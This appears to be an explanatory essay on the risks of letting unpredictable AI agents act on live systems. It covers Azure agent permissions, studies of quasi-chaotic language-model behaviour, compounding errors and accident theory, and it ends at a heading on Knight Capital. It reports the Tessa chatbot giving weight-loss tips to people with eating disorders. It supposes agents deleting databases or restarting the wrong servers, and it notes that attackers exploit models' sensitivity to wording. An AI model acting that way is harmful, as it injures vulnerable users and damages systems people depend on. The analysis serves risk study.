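# Giving hard-to-predict AI systems control over processes in critical institutions

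## The worry and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take a series of actions towards a goal. Companies, public bodies and operators of essential services have begun to connect agents to live systems, meaning systems that real users or services currently depend on. Nobody can say in advance what an agent will do in a given case, and many organisations lack the staff, backups or procedures to catch and undo its errors. The worry is that using unpredictable agents in such organisations makes fragile institutions more fragile.

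Microsoft offers an agent of this kind to customers of Azure, its cloud computing service. *Security context*, a page of the product's documentation, describes a repair. The agent finds that an application has an invalid connection string, the line of text the application uses to reach its storage. A first-line engineer asks the agent to fix the problem, and it drafts a plan to correct the setting and restart the application. The engineer's role does not allow her to approve the plan, so the agent sends it to an administrator, who approves it. The agent then uses its own credentials to change the setting and restart the application.

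The language model has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, and on its own it can do nothing else. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, describe the agent as the larger structure around the model, which adds memory, tools and a loop in which the result of each action feeds into the choice of the next. The model acts through tool calls. It writes a command in an agreed format, ordinary software recognises and runs it, and the result goes back to the model as more text. According to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, the Azure agent can run any command that a person could type into Azure's command-line tool, including harmless queries but also commands that resize a machine or change who has access to what.

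A permission is what the agent's credentials technically allow it to do. A model instructed to leave the billing database alone may still write a command that changes it, because the instruction is only more text for the model to process. The cloud system enforces permissions outside the model, so it blocks a forbidden command however the model came to write it. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* explains that each agent has its own identity, with no access until the customer assigns it a group of resources. At the "Reader" level the agent can inspect settings and logs; at the "Privileged" level it can also change things. The boundary is weaker than it looks, because a Reader agent can ask an administrator to let it use their credentials for a single operation, and a customer who wants to take back one permission has to remove the whole group of resources from the agent's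 access.

### Advising, acting after approval, acting alone

An agent can advise and leave the action to a person, prepare the action and wait for approval, or act alone and report afterwards. The Azure agent has a setting for each, which Microsoft calls ReadOnly, Review and Autonomous. Zhu and colleagues recount how coding assistants moved along the same scale within a few years. Programmers used to paste snippets into a chatbot and read its suggestions, whereas newer assistants search a whole project, edit many files and run the code on the user's machine.

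One agent can be at several points on the scale at once. Microsoft's *Run modes* says that even in Review mode, the agent asks for approval only before operations on Azure infrastructure. It sends emails, posts messages and queries outside data sources without asking, unless the customer adds further controls. New incident response plans default to Autonomous mode, although the same page recommends Review mode for incidents in the live (production) environment.

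Microsoft advises customers to begin with Review, watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, and then switch the types of case they consistently approve to Autonomous. A few good weeks are fair evidence of an agent's average performance but much weaker evidence about its rare failures. Suppose an administrator checks 100 proposals and finds them all sound. An agent that fails in 3 percent of cases would still have about a one in twenty chance of producing that record (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), so the administrator cannot rule out a failure rate that high. Even this calculation assumes that the cases are independent and that next month's cases will resemble last month's.

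### The argument in four steps

1. AI agents are hard to predict case by case.
2. Organisations are giving them the power to act on live systems.
3. Many of these organisations cannot reliably catch or undo errors.
4. Errors that would have stayed small therefore become large.

The claim about prediction concerns single cases and is compatible with good averages. A system can be quasi-chaotic, meaning that it is regular on average but a small change in input or conditions can produce a very different result in a single case. *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*, a column on the homeland-security news site HSToday, gives the basic reason, which is that a machine learning system applies patterns learned from data and does not simply follow programmed instructions. The essay *Complex Systems are Hard to Control* argues more broadly that straightforward attempts to control complex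 systems, including deep learning systems, have unintended consequences. This analogy is a reason for suspicion, but it does not measure how unpredictable AI systems are. A high average score would not refute the claim, but repeated trials could if the same agent, given the same task many times in slightly different wordings, produced results within a narrow range whose worst case its operator could state beforehand.

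Records of how agents are used can help test the second step. It would fail if agents were confined to advice and test copies, or if their powers grew slowly enough for staff and procedures to keep pace. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* supports the possibility of slow growth. It argues that AI has its effects when people turn new methods into applications and those applications spread through the economy, and that there are limits on how fast each stage can happen. *The AI Impact Summit must focus on pathways, not pilots* (2026), from the US think tank the Atlantic Council, cites research in which organisations abandoned as much as 30 percent of generative AI projects after the proof of concept. It adds that technically successful pilots often stall because staff do not trust them or because nobody has settled who is accountable. These problems slow adoption,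 but on the same figure at least 70 percent of projects continue past the proof of concept.

How much an error matters depends heavily on the organisation around it. An agent that performs 10,000 actions a month and gets 1 percent of them wrong makes 100 errors. Five of these get through if staff catch 95 percent in time, and 50 if they catch half. A vulnerable institution is short of the staff, slack, backups or correction procedures needed to catch and undo a system's errors. Institutions can also become more vulnerable over time. In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course.

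General business surveys offer little direct evidence on this third step. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey in which about 74 percent of the small-business owners who use AI had no formal policy on how employees may use it. But the owners were all alumni of a Goldman Sachs training programme, and a firm without a formal policy may still notice when something breaks. Incident records and drills would be far better evidence. If ordinary organisations, including short-staffed ones, regularly spotted agents' errors and restored service before users suffered, the third step would be wrong.

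The conclusion also depends on small errors being able to grow. How much harm an error does depends partly on where it happens. Pendleton and colleagues contrast a failed model at a bank, which may send a customer an unneeded fraud alert, with a failed control system at a utility, which might cut off power and water. Errors can also spread through an agent's plan, because a slight misjudgement early on can affect every later task that depends on it. Zhu and colleagues call this weakness planning fragility. Users' trust adds to the damage as well. Stanford Law School's *The Cardboard Cockpit and the Apprentice's Broom*, an essay about chatbots, argues that a system that performs well becomes more dangerous as people rely on it, because each increase in trust widens the reach of any failure that nobody tested for.

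People and conventional software also make mistakes, so evidence against this last step would have to compare agents' failures with theirs. If agents' failures proved no more frequent, no larger and no harder to reverse than those of the staff and programs they replaced, the conclusion would not hold even if all three premises were true.

### Neither misuse nor a hostile goal

Two better-known fears about AI resemble this one. The first is deliberate misuse. Kolt (2024), writing in a law review, gives the example of drug-discovery tools that people can repurpose to design chemical weapons, and also describes the malfunction of AI systems that control critical infrastructure or access to essential services. The four-step argument is about malfunction and does not require anyone to intend harm. A World Economic Forum article (2017) made a similar distinction when technology executives warned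 the United Nations about autonomous weapons. It said that terrorists and despots might misuse such machines, but that the unpredictable behaviour complex systems can produce by themselves was a bigger threat.

The other fear is of an AI that pursues a goal at odds with human interests. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) traces this fear back at least to the early 2000s and to thought experiments such as the paperclip maximiser, a machine that pursues a harmless-sounding objective by means contrary to human values. Such a machine is dangerous because it is effective, but an agent can also do harm by mistake, for example by restarting the wrong server. Proof that no current model has hostile goals would therefore not affect the four steps.

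The Stanford Law School essay describes a case of harm with neither ingredient. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, replaced its human helpline staff with a chatbot named Tessa. Within days Tessa was giving weight-loss tips to people with eating disorders, and the charity shut it down. The essay attributes the harm to missing constraints and rushed deployment, and adds that fluent prose makes an untested chatbot look like a tested one. Tessa could only talk. If it had been an agent with permission to change records or cancel appointments, the lack of testing would have put those at risk too.

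### Why organisations hurry

Operators of essential services used to plan an upgrade, buy it, test it and bring it in gradually. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* reports that AI has disrupted this cycle, and attributes the disruption to competitive pressure, operational demands and the promise of efficiency. But the Stanford essay, which firmly supports more testing, concedes that slower deployment delays improvements and may make a firm less competitive.

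Cost is the motive that managers report most readily. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) presents a survey of 1,719 people that the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June 2026. About 80 percent of respondents at organisations that use AI said their organisations were seeking efficiency from it. Only 37 percent attributed any effect on operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. Some 39 percent expected AI to shrink their workforce over the coming year, while 14 percent said it had done so over the past year. Managers are therefore acting largely on savings they have yet to see. If the expected job cuts come, some of the people who leave may be the ones who would have noticed an agent's mistake.

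A health service that is short of staff has a reason to want an AI system that helps it serve more patients, but it also has fewer people to check the system's work. In the US federal government, by contrast, a lack of technical staff seems to have slowed adoption. *Assessing the State of AI Adoption Across the Federal Government* (Wirtschafter, 2026) lists it among the obstacles, along with procurement rules, risk aversion and low public trust.

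Governments face political pressure to adopt AI quickly. In the United States, the Biden and Trump administrations both promoted it, and reported uses in federal agencies rose from roughly 700 in 2023 to more than 3,600 in 2025, by Wirtschafter's count, though she cautions that agencies report inconsistently. Atlantic Council's *The road to the AI Impact Summit* (2026) observes that other governments increasingly treat AI as essential to economic competitiveness, public services and their own political legitimacy. A minister or agency head who sees AI this way will find it hard to defend a slow rollout.

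### How many businesses use AI, and for what

McKinsey's survey defines agents as systems based on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 percent said they were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 percent in 2025. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. These figures come from a consultancy's questionnaire, and respondents judged for themselves whether they were "scaling" agents.

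The US government's figures are lower and cover all kinds of AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that between 17 and 20 percent of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. By early October the share had reached 24.6 percent, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a summary of the same survey by the consultant Kent Applied. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated that an average of about 41 percent of firms with 250 or more employees used AI over the six survey rounds to 4 October, compared with 21 to 24 percent of firms with fewer than 50.

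Such numbers depend heavily on the wording of the question. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 12 percent of the largest firms said yes in September of that year. It then asked about use in any business function, and Willison shows that the figure was around 30 percent by February. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI.

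Most of this use does not give AI control. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a special set of Census questions, which about one business in ten answered. Firms with AI used it most often in sales and marketing, and least often in production, distribution and sourcing. Writing and editing were by far the most common tasks for generative AI, and 66 percent of firms used AI solely to help with tasks that people still perform. Agents are rarer still among small firms. *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (The Tribune, 2026) reports that 18 percent of the AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey use them.

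Counts of this kind can still understate how exposed an organisation is to AI. Tinkoff and colleagues found that organisations most often scale agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. An IT department holds the credentials to the systems the rest of the organisation runs on, so a manufacturer may report no AI in its production processes while an agent in its IT department has permission to restart the servers those processes need.

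## In what sense language models behave chaotically

The first step of the argument is that AI agents are hard to predict case by case, and people who make this claim often call language models chaotic. The word means disorder in everyday speech, but a chaotic system in the mathematical sense can follow exact rules with no element of chance. It is unpredictable because two copies that start in almost the same state soon end up in very different ones, a property called sensitive dependence on initial conditions.

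### Chaos and the Lyapunov exponent

A rule as simple as repeatedly replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x) can produce chaos. Starting from 0.2, the first step gives 4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the second gives 4 × 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.9216. The table compares this sequence with one that starts a millionth higher.

| Step | Starting from 0.2 | Starting from 0.200001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
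| 0 | 0.2 | 0.200001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.58542 | 0.58538 | 0.00004 |
| 10 | 0.14784 | 0.14875 | 0.0009 |
| 15 | 0.00394 | 0.01072 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 0.82001 | 0.03137 | 0.79 |

The gap roughly doubles at each step. After ten steps it is still below a thousandth, but after 20 it is about as wide as the whole range of possible values. From then on, the first sequence gives no useful information about the second.

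The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, measures how fast such gaps grow. A small starting gap δ₀ becomes about δ₀e^(λt) after t steps. Neighbouring paths separate exponentially if λ is positive and converge if it is negative. For the rule above, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69, so the gap doubles at every step. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the formal definition, which is the average growth rate over an endless run for an infinitely small starting gap.

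According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026), a gap of size δ grows to order one in about ln(1/δ)/λ steps. With λ = 0.69, a gap of one millionth takes 13.8/0.69, or 20 steps. Because the formula is logarithmic, knowing the starting value a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only ten steps. Weather forecasts have a limited horizon for the same reason.

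A language model's results can vary from one run to the next for three reasons: random sampling, rounding differences in the computation, and small changes in the wording or layout of its input. Only the third closely resembles the example in the table. An operator can address each one differently.

### Random sampling

At each step a language model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If an agent's only two candidates are "restart" and "delete", and "restart" scores 2 points higher, the probability of "restart" at temperature T is e^(2/T)/(e^(2/T) + 1), which is 88 percent at T = 1 and 98 percent at T = 0.5. At temperature zero the software should in theory always choose the most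 likely token, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains.

This agent would choose "delete" in 12 percent of runs at T = 1, even if its input never changed. This variation comes from random draws, not from chaos. Operators who control the software can remove it by setting the temperature to zero or fixing the seed, the number from which the software generates those draws.

A low temperature can also make a model's output worse. Farid ran GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on one prompt at three temperatures. It fell into a repeating loop at 0.3, wrote coherent text at 0.9 and wrote incoherent text at 1.6. Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that writes out its reasoning, was most accurate on a set of mathematics problems at 0.6. Below that, it reworked the same step until it reached its output limit. These models are far smaller than the ones companies put in charge of servers, so the exact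 temperatures may not apply to those larger models.

### Rounding differences at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, the same request can produce different answers. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, gives an extreme example. A computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 after it is added to 10²⁰, but it evaluates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

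In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab concluded that varying load on the server is the main reason almost all hosted models give varying answers to the same prompt (quoted in Willison, 2025). Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Engineers had previously blamed the parallel processors in graphics chips, which may finish their work in a different order each time. The calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, but users do not choose which batch their request lands in. An agent's plan for one company can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at the time.

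The lab released code that makes the result independent of the batch. In *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, the security blogger msuiche describes this as a trade-off against speed. Providers can therefore fix rounding differences if they accept slower performance, but a customer who rents a model has to rely on the provider to do so.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same tests varied by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) adds that rounding also shifts the model's token probabilities, so it may affect performance at higher temperatures too, where random sampling hides the effect.

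Rounding matters most when two candidate tokens are nearly tied. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, made extremely small changes to the numbers that represent a prompt inside two open models. Most changes had no effect on the model's final internal state, but a few made it jump suddenly. The team then adjusted the internal representation of the prompt "The capital of France is" until the top two tokens were almost tied. They varied this adjusted representation by up to one part in a hundred million across a grid of points, and about 16 percent of neighbouring points gave different winning tokens. They had to construct this near-tie because one token would normally lead clearly.

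In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) compared near-ties with clear choices in text that a model had produced. They simulated a committee in which five agents, all running the same small model, debated health financing for 20 rounds. They disturbed the model's internal state at chosen tokens and checked whether the text changed within the next ten tokens. It changed in 604 of 5,120 trials at near-ties and in none of 2,560 trials at clear choices. Some disturbances were as large as the internal state itself. With disturbances of up to a tenth of that size, the text changed in 142 of 3,840 trials at near-ties.

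The researchers followed 15 of the changed texts to the end of the debate. The wording stayed different in all 15, but only four changed any agent's preferences or the decision, including three that ended with a different final decision. The researchers selected these cases, so the counts do not measure how often a committee would change its mind. Still, one token can be enough to change a decision, though a debate can also reach the same result in different words.

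### Wording, order and format

Even after an operator removes random sampling and rounding differences, the input can still vary. Two engineers will describe the same fault in different words, and a monitoring system may list the same warnings in a different order.

In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) isolated the effect of such changes. They again used committees of five agents that debated for 20 rounds, this time on 12 policy scenarios, and made sure that repeated runs on the same text were identical. They prepared 20 versions of each scenario: the original, ten rephrasings and nine with different formatting. They checked by hand that every version kept the same facts, figures and options. The committees' preferences still drifted apart over the rounds, and different versions often led to different recommendations.

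Debate seems to have enlarged existing differences. When the agents judged each scenario once and independently, their decisions often depended less on the wording. In four scenarios, the researchers also cut the number of earlier arguments each agent could see from 15 to three, and the committees diverged more slowly in all four.

Shimao and colleagues also estimated a growth rate similar to a Lyapunov exponent for commercial models at temperature zero, this time by repeating identical inputs. In one scenario, the rate was 0.022 per round for five copies of GPT-4.1-mini without assigned roles and 0.095 for a mixture of models from several developers. The gap between runs doubles about every seven rounds at the higher rate, but would take 31 rounds to double at the lower one, longer than the 20-round debate. These committees were far less unstable than the rule in the table, which doubles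 its gap at every step, and 20 rounds are too few to show convincingly that the growth was exponential. The team treats the rate as a practical index and does not claim to have proved chaos.

Conversation can also make models more stable. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026), pairs of agents played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate with the other or betray them. At temperature zero, two of the four models varied between runs only when they could not exchange messages. The other two were mostly stable in either case, but became unstable when they exchanged messages in a version of the game with a "social" framing. A company that connects several agents therefore cannot assume that communication will make them either more or less stable.

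Single models are sensitive to irrelevant changes too. Islam and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which small changes to the persona assigned in the prompt made 13.78 percent of a model's correct answers wrong. An average score hides this if other answers change from wrong to right.

### Attempts to measure an exponent

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, looked for a Lyapunov exponent in one model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They ran it at temperature zero, made tiny random changes to the internal representation of a prompt, and compared the resulting texts. In about 90 percent of pairs, the two texts began identically, although the model's internal state differed slightly between the runs. Then one token differed, so the model was continuing two different texts, and the runs rapidly diverged.

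Because the two runs diverge abruptly, the researchers could not fit an exponential curve to the separation or obtain a reliable exponent. They suggest counting the tokens before the first difference instead. They still regard the pattern as a sign of chaos, but someone monitoring the system would see no gradual drift in the text before the runs diverged.

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, avoided the jumps by changing how text feeds back into the model. Normally the software picks one token and adds it to the input. Jones instead fed back an average of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities, so that the input could vary smoothly. Models from three families then showed both repeating loops and chaos with positive exponents, depending on the temperature and on a fixed push that Jones added to the model's internal state. In the smallest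 model, the rounding differences caused by rearranging the batch changed the text in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in only seven of 192 repeating ones.

Some newer methods of running models feed back averages of this kind, but Jones stresses that ordinary text generation is a different system. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) reports a slightly positive exponent of 0.196, but for a small experimental model with a different design. Farid lists the exponent for ordinary generation as an open problem that nobody has yet measured. Most of this research uses small open models because experimenters need access to a model's internal numbers, so it provides little evidence about the most capable commercial systems.

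### Kingsbury's case

The software engineer Kyle Kingsbury, who writes as aphyr, argued in April 2026 that models are chaotic both in isolation and inside other systems. He points out that a model may change its answer if someone changes the formatting, rephrases the question or reorders sentences that do not depend on one another. An attacker can exploit this with a synonym, a misspelling or an invisible character that a person would overlook. When models exchange messages, each one's output becomes the other's input, so each affects what the other writes next.

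Kingsbury thinks that models have attractors, which are regions that a system tends to move into and stay in, so they do not wander at random. ChatGPT 5.2, for example, got stuck repeating the phrase "geschniegelt und geschniegelt" while also producing statements that the phrase was wrong. Models can similarly get stuck on a mistaken approach to a problem until a person interrupts.

The simplest attractor is a repetition loop, which Farid explains sustains itself because each repetition adds another copy of the phrase to the input and so makes further repetition more likely. If the repeated token scores Δ points higher than the next-highest token, the chance of leaving the loop at that point is roughly e^(−Δ/T) at a low temperature T. With Δ = 4, this is about 2 percent at T = 1 and 0.03 percent at T = 0.5. In GPT-2, Δ grew over the first few cycles and then levelled off. An agent caught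 in such a loop is quite predictable, but it may keep sending the same harmful command.

Kingsbury also argues that plausible output is hard to check. Models usually write correct sentences and use the right technical vocabulary, and people are bad at finding subtle mistakes in work that is mostly right. He therefore recommends models for jobs in which checking is easy or mistakes do not matter. A friend of his uses them to turn design drawings into realistic images, which would take hours to make by hand but take only minutes to inspect. Models are poorly suited to summarizing technical reports, because a reader can find out what a summary omits only by reading the whole report.

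Even a model that was not chaotic, and gave exactly the same answer every time, could make errors that nobody noticed. Sensitivity to wording makes checking harder because an answer that someone has verified for one wording of a question may not hold for another.

Kingsbury concedes in a footnote that only some of the papers he cites try to measure Lyapunov exponents, though he thinks the qualitative point still holds. He introduces his series of posts, *The Future of Everything is Lies, I Guess*, as neither balanced nor complete, and much of its evidence is anecdotes from colleagues. The controlled experiments support his claims about wording and about groups of models in the systems researchers have tested, but they do not show that all models are chaotic.

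### How errors add up over many steps

Long tasks can fail often even when each step is very reliable and nothing chaotic happens. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes n steps without an error with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would complete 100 steps without an error only about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

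If people or software catch and repair 90 percent of the errors, only 0.1 percent of steps leave an uncorrected error, and the success rate over 100 steps rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90 percent. This lets an agent work about ten times as long at the same risk, but a task of 1,000 steps would bring the success rate back down to 37 percent.

The calculation assumes that any uncaught error ruins the task and that errors are independent. Many errors do no lasting damage, which makes the estimate too pessimistic. But a model's mistakes stay in its input, so one error may raise the chance of the next. People may also catch far fewer than the assumed 90 percent of errors if they are as hard to see as Kingsbury believes. Some programmers ask a second and third model to criticise the first one's work, but Kingsbury considers it an open question whether this reduces errors enough. A third reviewer will add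 little if all the models have the same blind spot.

### Prediction, control and the word "chaotic"

An ordinary language model is not chaotic in the strict sense. The strict definition requires starting points that can be arbitrarily close together, but two different texts must differ by at least one character. A model that runs at temperature zero on perfectly repeatable hardware and reads only a fixed number of recent tokens also has a finite number of possible inputs, so it must eventually return to an earlier one and then repeat the same sequence forever. If that loop is stable, nearby paths converge on it instead of separating as they would under chaos.

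A weather simulation on a digital computer would also fail to meet the strict definition of chaos, because it too has a finite number of states. A system with attractors can still be chaotic, since it can stay within one region while its exact path remains unpredictable. The strict definition means we can't claim that language models have been mathematically proved chaotic, but a committee of models can still change its recommendation when someone reformats the question.

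A more serious objection is that people can often control what they cannot predict. In the rule from the table, a value of exactly 0.75 stays where it is, because 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75. This balance is unstable, since any small deviation doubles at the next step. Suppose a controller measures x after every step, with an error of at most 0.001, and moves x back towards 0.75 by the deviation it measured. Each correction leaves a deviation of at most 0.001, which grows to at most about 0.002 before the next correction. The controller can therefore keep x close to 0.75 indefinitely, even if it cannot predict where x would go if left alone.

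The controller must correct x frequently. If it acted only at every tenth step, a deviation of 0.001 could grow about a thousandfold between corrections, and x could be almost anywhere. The controller must also be able to move x back, whereas an agent's operator may be unable to undo what the agent has done. An operator who sees an agent drafting a bad plan can stop it, but cannot restore a deleted database that has no backup.

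Experiments on steering language models have had mixed results. Shimao and colleagues found that shorter memories made committees of models more stable. Farid tested three automatic controllers that adjusted GPT-2's temperature or rolled back its text when it began to loop. The controllers removed exact repetition, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. However, coherent text is a different goal from safe action, and a permission setting that blocks a deletion works even if no one can predict what the model will write.

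People are unpredictable too. A manager cannot know exactly what a new clerk will write, and a tired clerk may misread an instruction. Organisations manage this through training, supervision and second signatures, so unpredictability alone is no reason to reject an agent. Kingsbury replies that people can usually judge a colleague's abilities from conversation or past work, whereas a model may solve problems in advanced calculus and then fail a simple word problem. He also claims that small changes in phrasing confuse models but would confuse few humans. This claim is plausible, but he supports it only with examples, and Shimao and colleagues did not test their reworded scenarios on human committees.

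The weaker term "quasi-chaotic" therefore fits the systems in these experiments, because some trivial differences changed the result and others had no effect. It does not imply that every small change matters, that differences grow at a known exponential rate, or that nobody can keep the system within safe limits. Measuring how often whole agents behave this way takes repeated trials, such as those in "The Hot Mess of AI". An operator can start by giving the agent the same fault report in 20 wordings and counting the different repairs it proposes.

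## How organisations turn small errors into large ones

An AI agent that restarts the wrong server does little harm if an engineer notices within a minute and knows what to do. The same mistake can stop work for a day if nobody can tell which server went down or what depends on it. Sociologists and engineers have spent decades studying why some organisations contain such errors and others make them worse.

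### Complexity and tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States in March 1979. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a relief valve stuck open, instruments gave partly contradictory readings, and the operators acted on a mistaken picture of the reactor. Their training had covered the faults they expected, but not this combination.

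Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) traces accidents that grow from small errors to two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that steps follow one another so quickly or directly that there is little time or slack to stop an error. Complexity produces unexpected combinations of small faults, and tight coupling lets them spread before anyone has worked out what is wrong. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident however well people manage it. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, not because they happen often.

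Either property is less dangerous without the other. A change to a university's timetable can disrupt exams, room bookings and staff contracts in ways nobody foresaw, but staff usually have weeks to fix the problems. Water released from a dam cannot be recovered, but a dam has few parts and engineers understand how they interact.

Accidents of this kind can happen even when no part is faulty. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes this point about AI and warns against confusing safety with better performance (AUC is a common accuracy score for AI models). Suppose one agent saves money by switching off idle servers, while another relies on idle servers as backups. Each does its job correctly, but together they leave the company without a backup. Testing either agent alone would not reveal the problem.

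Adding an agent can increase both of Perrow's properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Ten programs that pass data along a chain have nine links. An agent with permission to read and change all ten creates a possible route between each of the 45 pairs. Most of these routes will never matter, but staff can no longer assume that a fault in one program won't affect the others. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that cascades of failures could become broader and harder to predict as people build autonomous agents into other systems.

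Agents tighten coupling by removing the delays that come with human work. If a supervisor takes half an hour to notice that an instruction has been misunderstood, a clerk who processes ten cases an hour will have mishandled five, while an agent that processes ten a minute will have mishandled 300. These effects depend on the agent's permissions and speed, so an agent that only reads logs and explains conflicting alarms might make a complex system easier to run.

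### The reply from high-reliability organisations

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow's pessimism. US nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the US air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California all ran complex, tightly coupled operations with very few serious accidents. Roberts proposed counting an organisation as a high-reliability organisation if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not.

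Later researchers, notably Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, described the habits such organisations share. Staff treat small anomalies as symptoms of a wider problem and resist simple explanations for them. They watch operations closely and practise recovering from errors as well as preventing them. In an emergency, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank.

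Both schools accept that complexity and tight coupling can produce accidents, but they disagree about whether good organisation can keep preventing them. This is hard to settle from safety records, because a plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year still has a 97 percent chance of going 30 years without one (0.999³⁰ ≈ 0.97). The schools also disagree about backups and double checks. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who compared the two theories, argued that extra safeguards can backfire because they add complexity, tempt each worker to rely on the others, and encourage managers to run the system faster.

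The optimistic school's findings offer limited reassurance to most organisations that adopt agents. The organisations it studied had highly trained staff, frequent practice and quick feedback on their decisions, all of which a vulnerable institution lacks. Their record is good evidence that people can run dangerous systems safely, but it also shows how much effort this takes.

### Lost practice and accepted warnings

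Automation can weaken the skills an organisation needs when the automation fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Machines take over the routine work and leave people the rare, difficult cases, but routine work is how people stay in practice. If five engineers deal with 200 faults a year, each handles 40. Once an AI agent takes over 95 percent, each engineer handles two, and those will probably be the hardest.

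People also pay less attention to a machine that rarely fails. *The Missing Variable* (2025) describes how a highly reliable AI system, combined with untrained, inattentive operators, can lead to complacency. Suppose an agent makes errors in 1 percent of cases and alert staff miss 5 percent of those errors. Then 0.05 percent of cases go wrong unnoticed. If the agent's error rate falls to 0.1 percent, but staff have grown used to trusting it and miss half its errors, the share is still 0.05 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a tenfold improvement in an agent could bring no gain in safety.

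Organisations can also become used to danger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term *normalization of deviance* for how a practice that breaks safety norms comes to seem normal because no disaster follows. She developed the idea in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds into its flight in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had documented damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets for years, but managers took each safe flight as evidence that the damage was acceptable. On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in freezing weather. By then, they had to prove that the launch was unsafe, rather than that it was safe.

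Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of this drift:

- Pressure to produce makes safety checks look like obstacles.
- Past success gives false assurance.
- The division of labour keeps warnings from the people who could act on them.
- Outside overseers lose their independence.

None of these requires anyone to act in bad faith. Vaughan found that the people who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe.

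Safe flights are some evidence of safety, so Barkett and colleagues go too far in calling it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as such evidence. But safe flights are only weak evidence about rare failures, as are a few good weeks with an AI agent. The worn seals were a direct warning, and the 24 safe missions before *Challenger*'s last flight did not cancel it.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a closer parallel to an agent whose permissions grow over time. Its MCAS software began as a minor system that pushed the aircraft's nose down only in rare situations. Boeing gradually expanded the software's authority and made it depend on a single sensor, and judged each change acceptable. After faulty sensor readings, MCAS repeatedly forced down the noses of two aircraft, which crashed in 2018 and 2019. A company that lets an agent act alone on one more type of case every month could follow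 a similar path, with each step seeming small compared with the last.

Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found such drift in every industry it examined, from oil and gas to healthcare. But they chose their own cases because investigators had documented those disasters unusually well, and they acknowledge that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Their argument about AI concerns the companies that develop it more than the organisations that use it.

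### Knight Capital: 45 minutes in 2012

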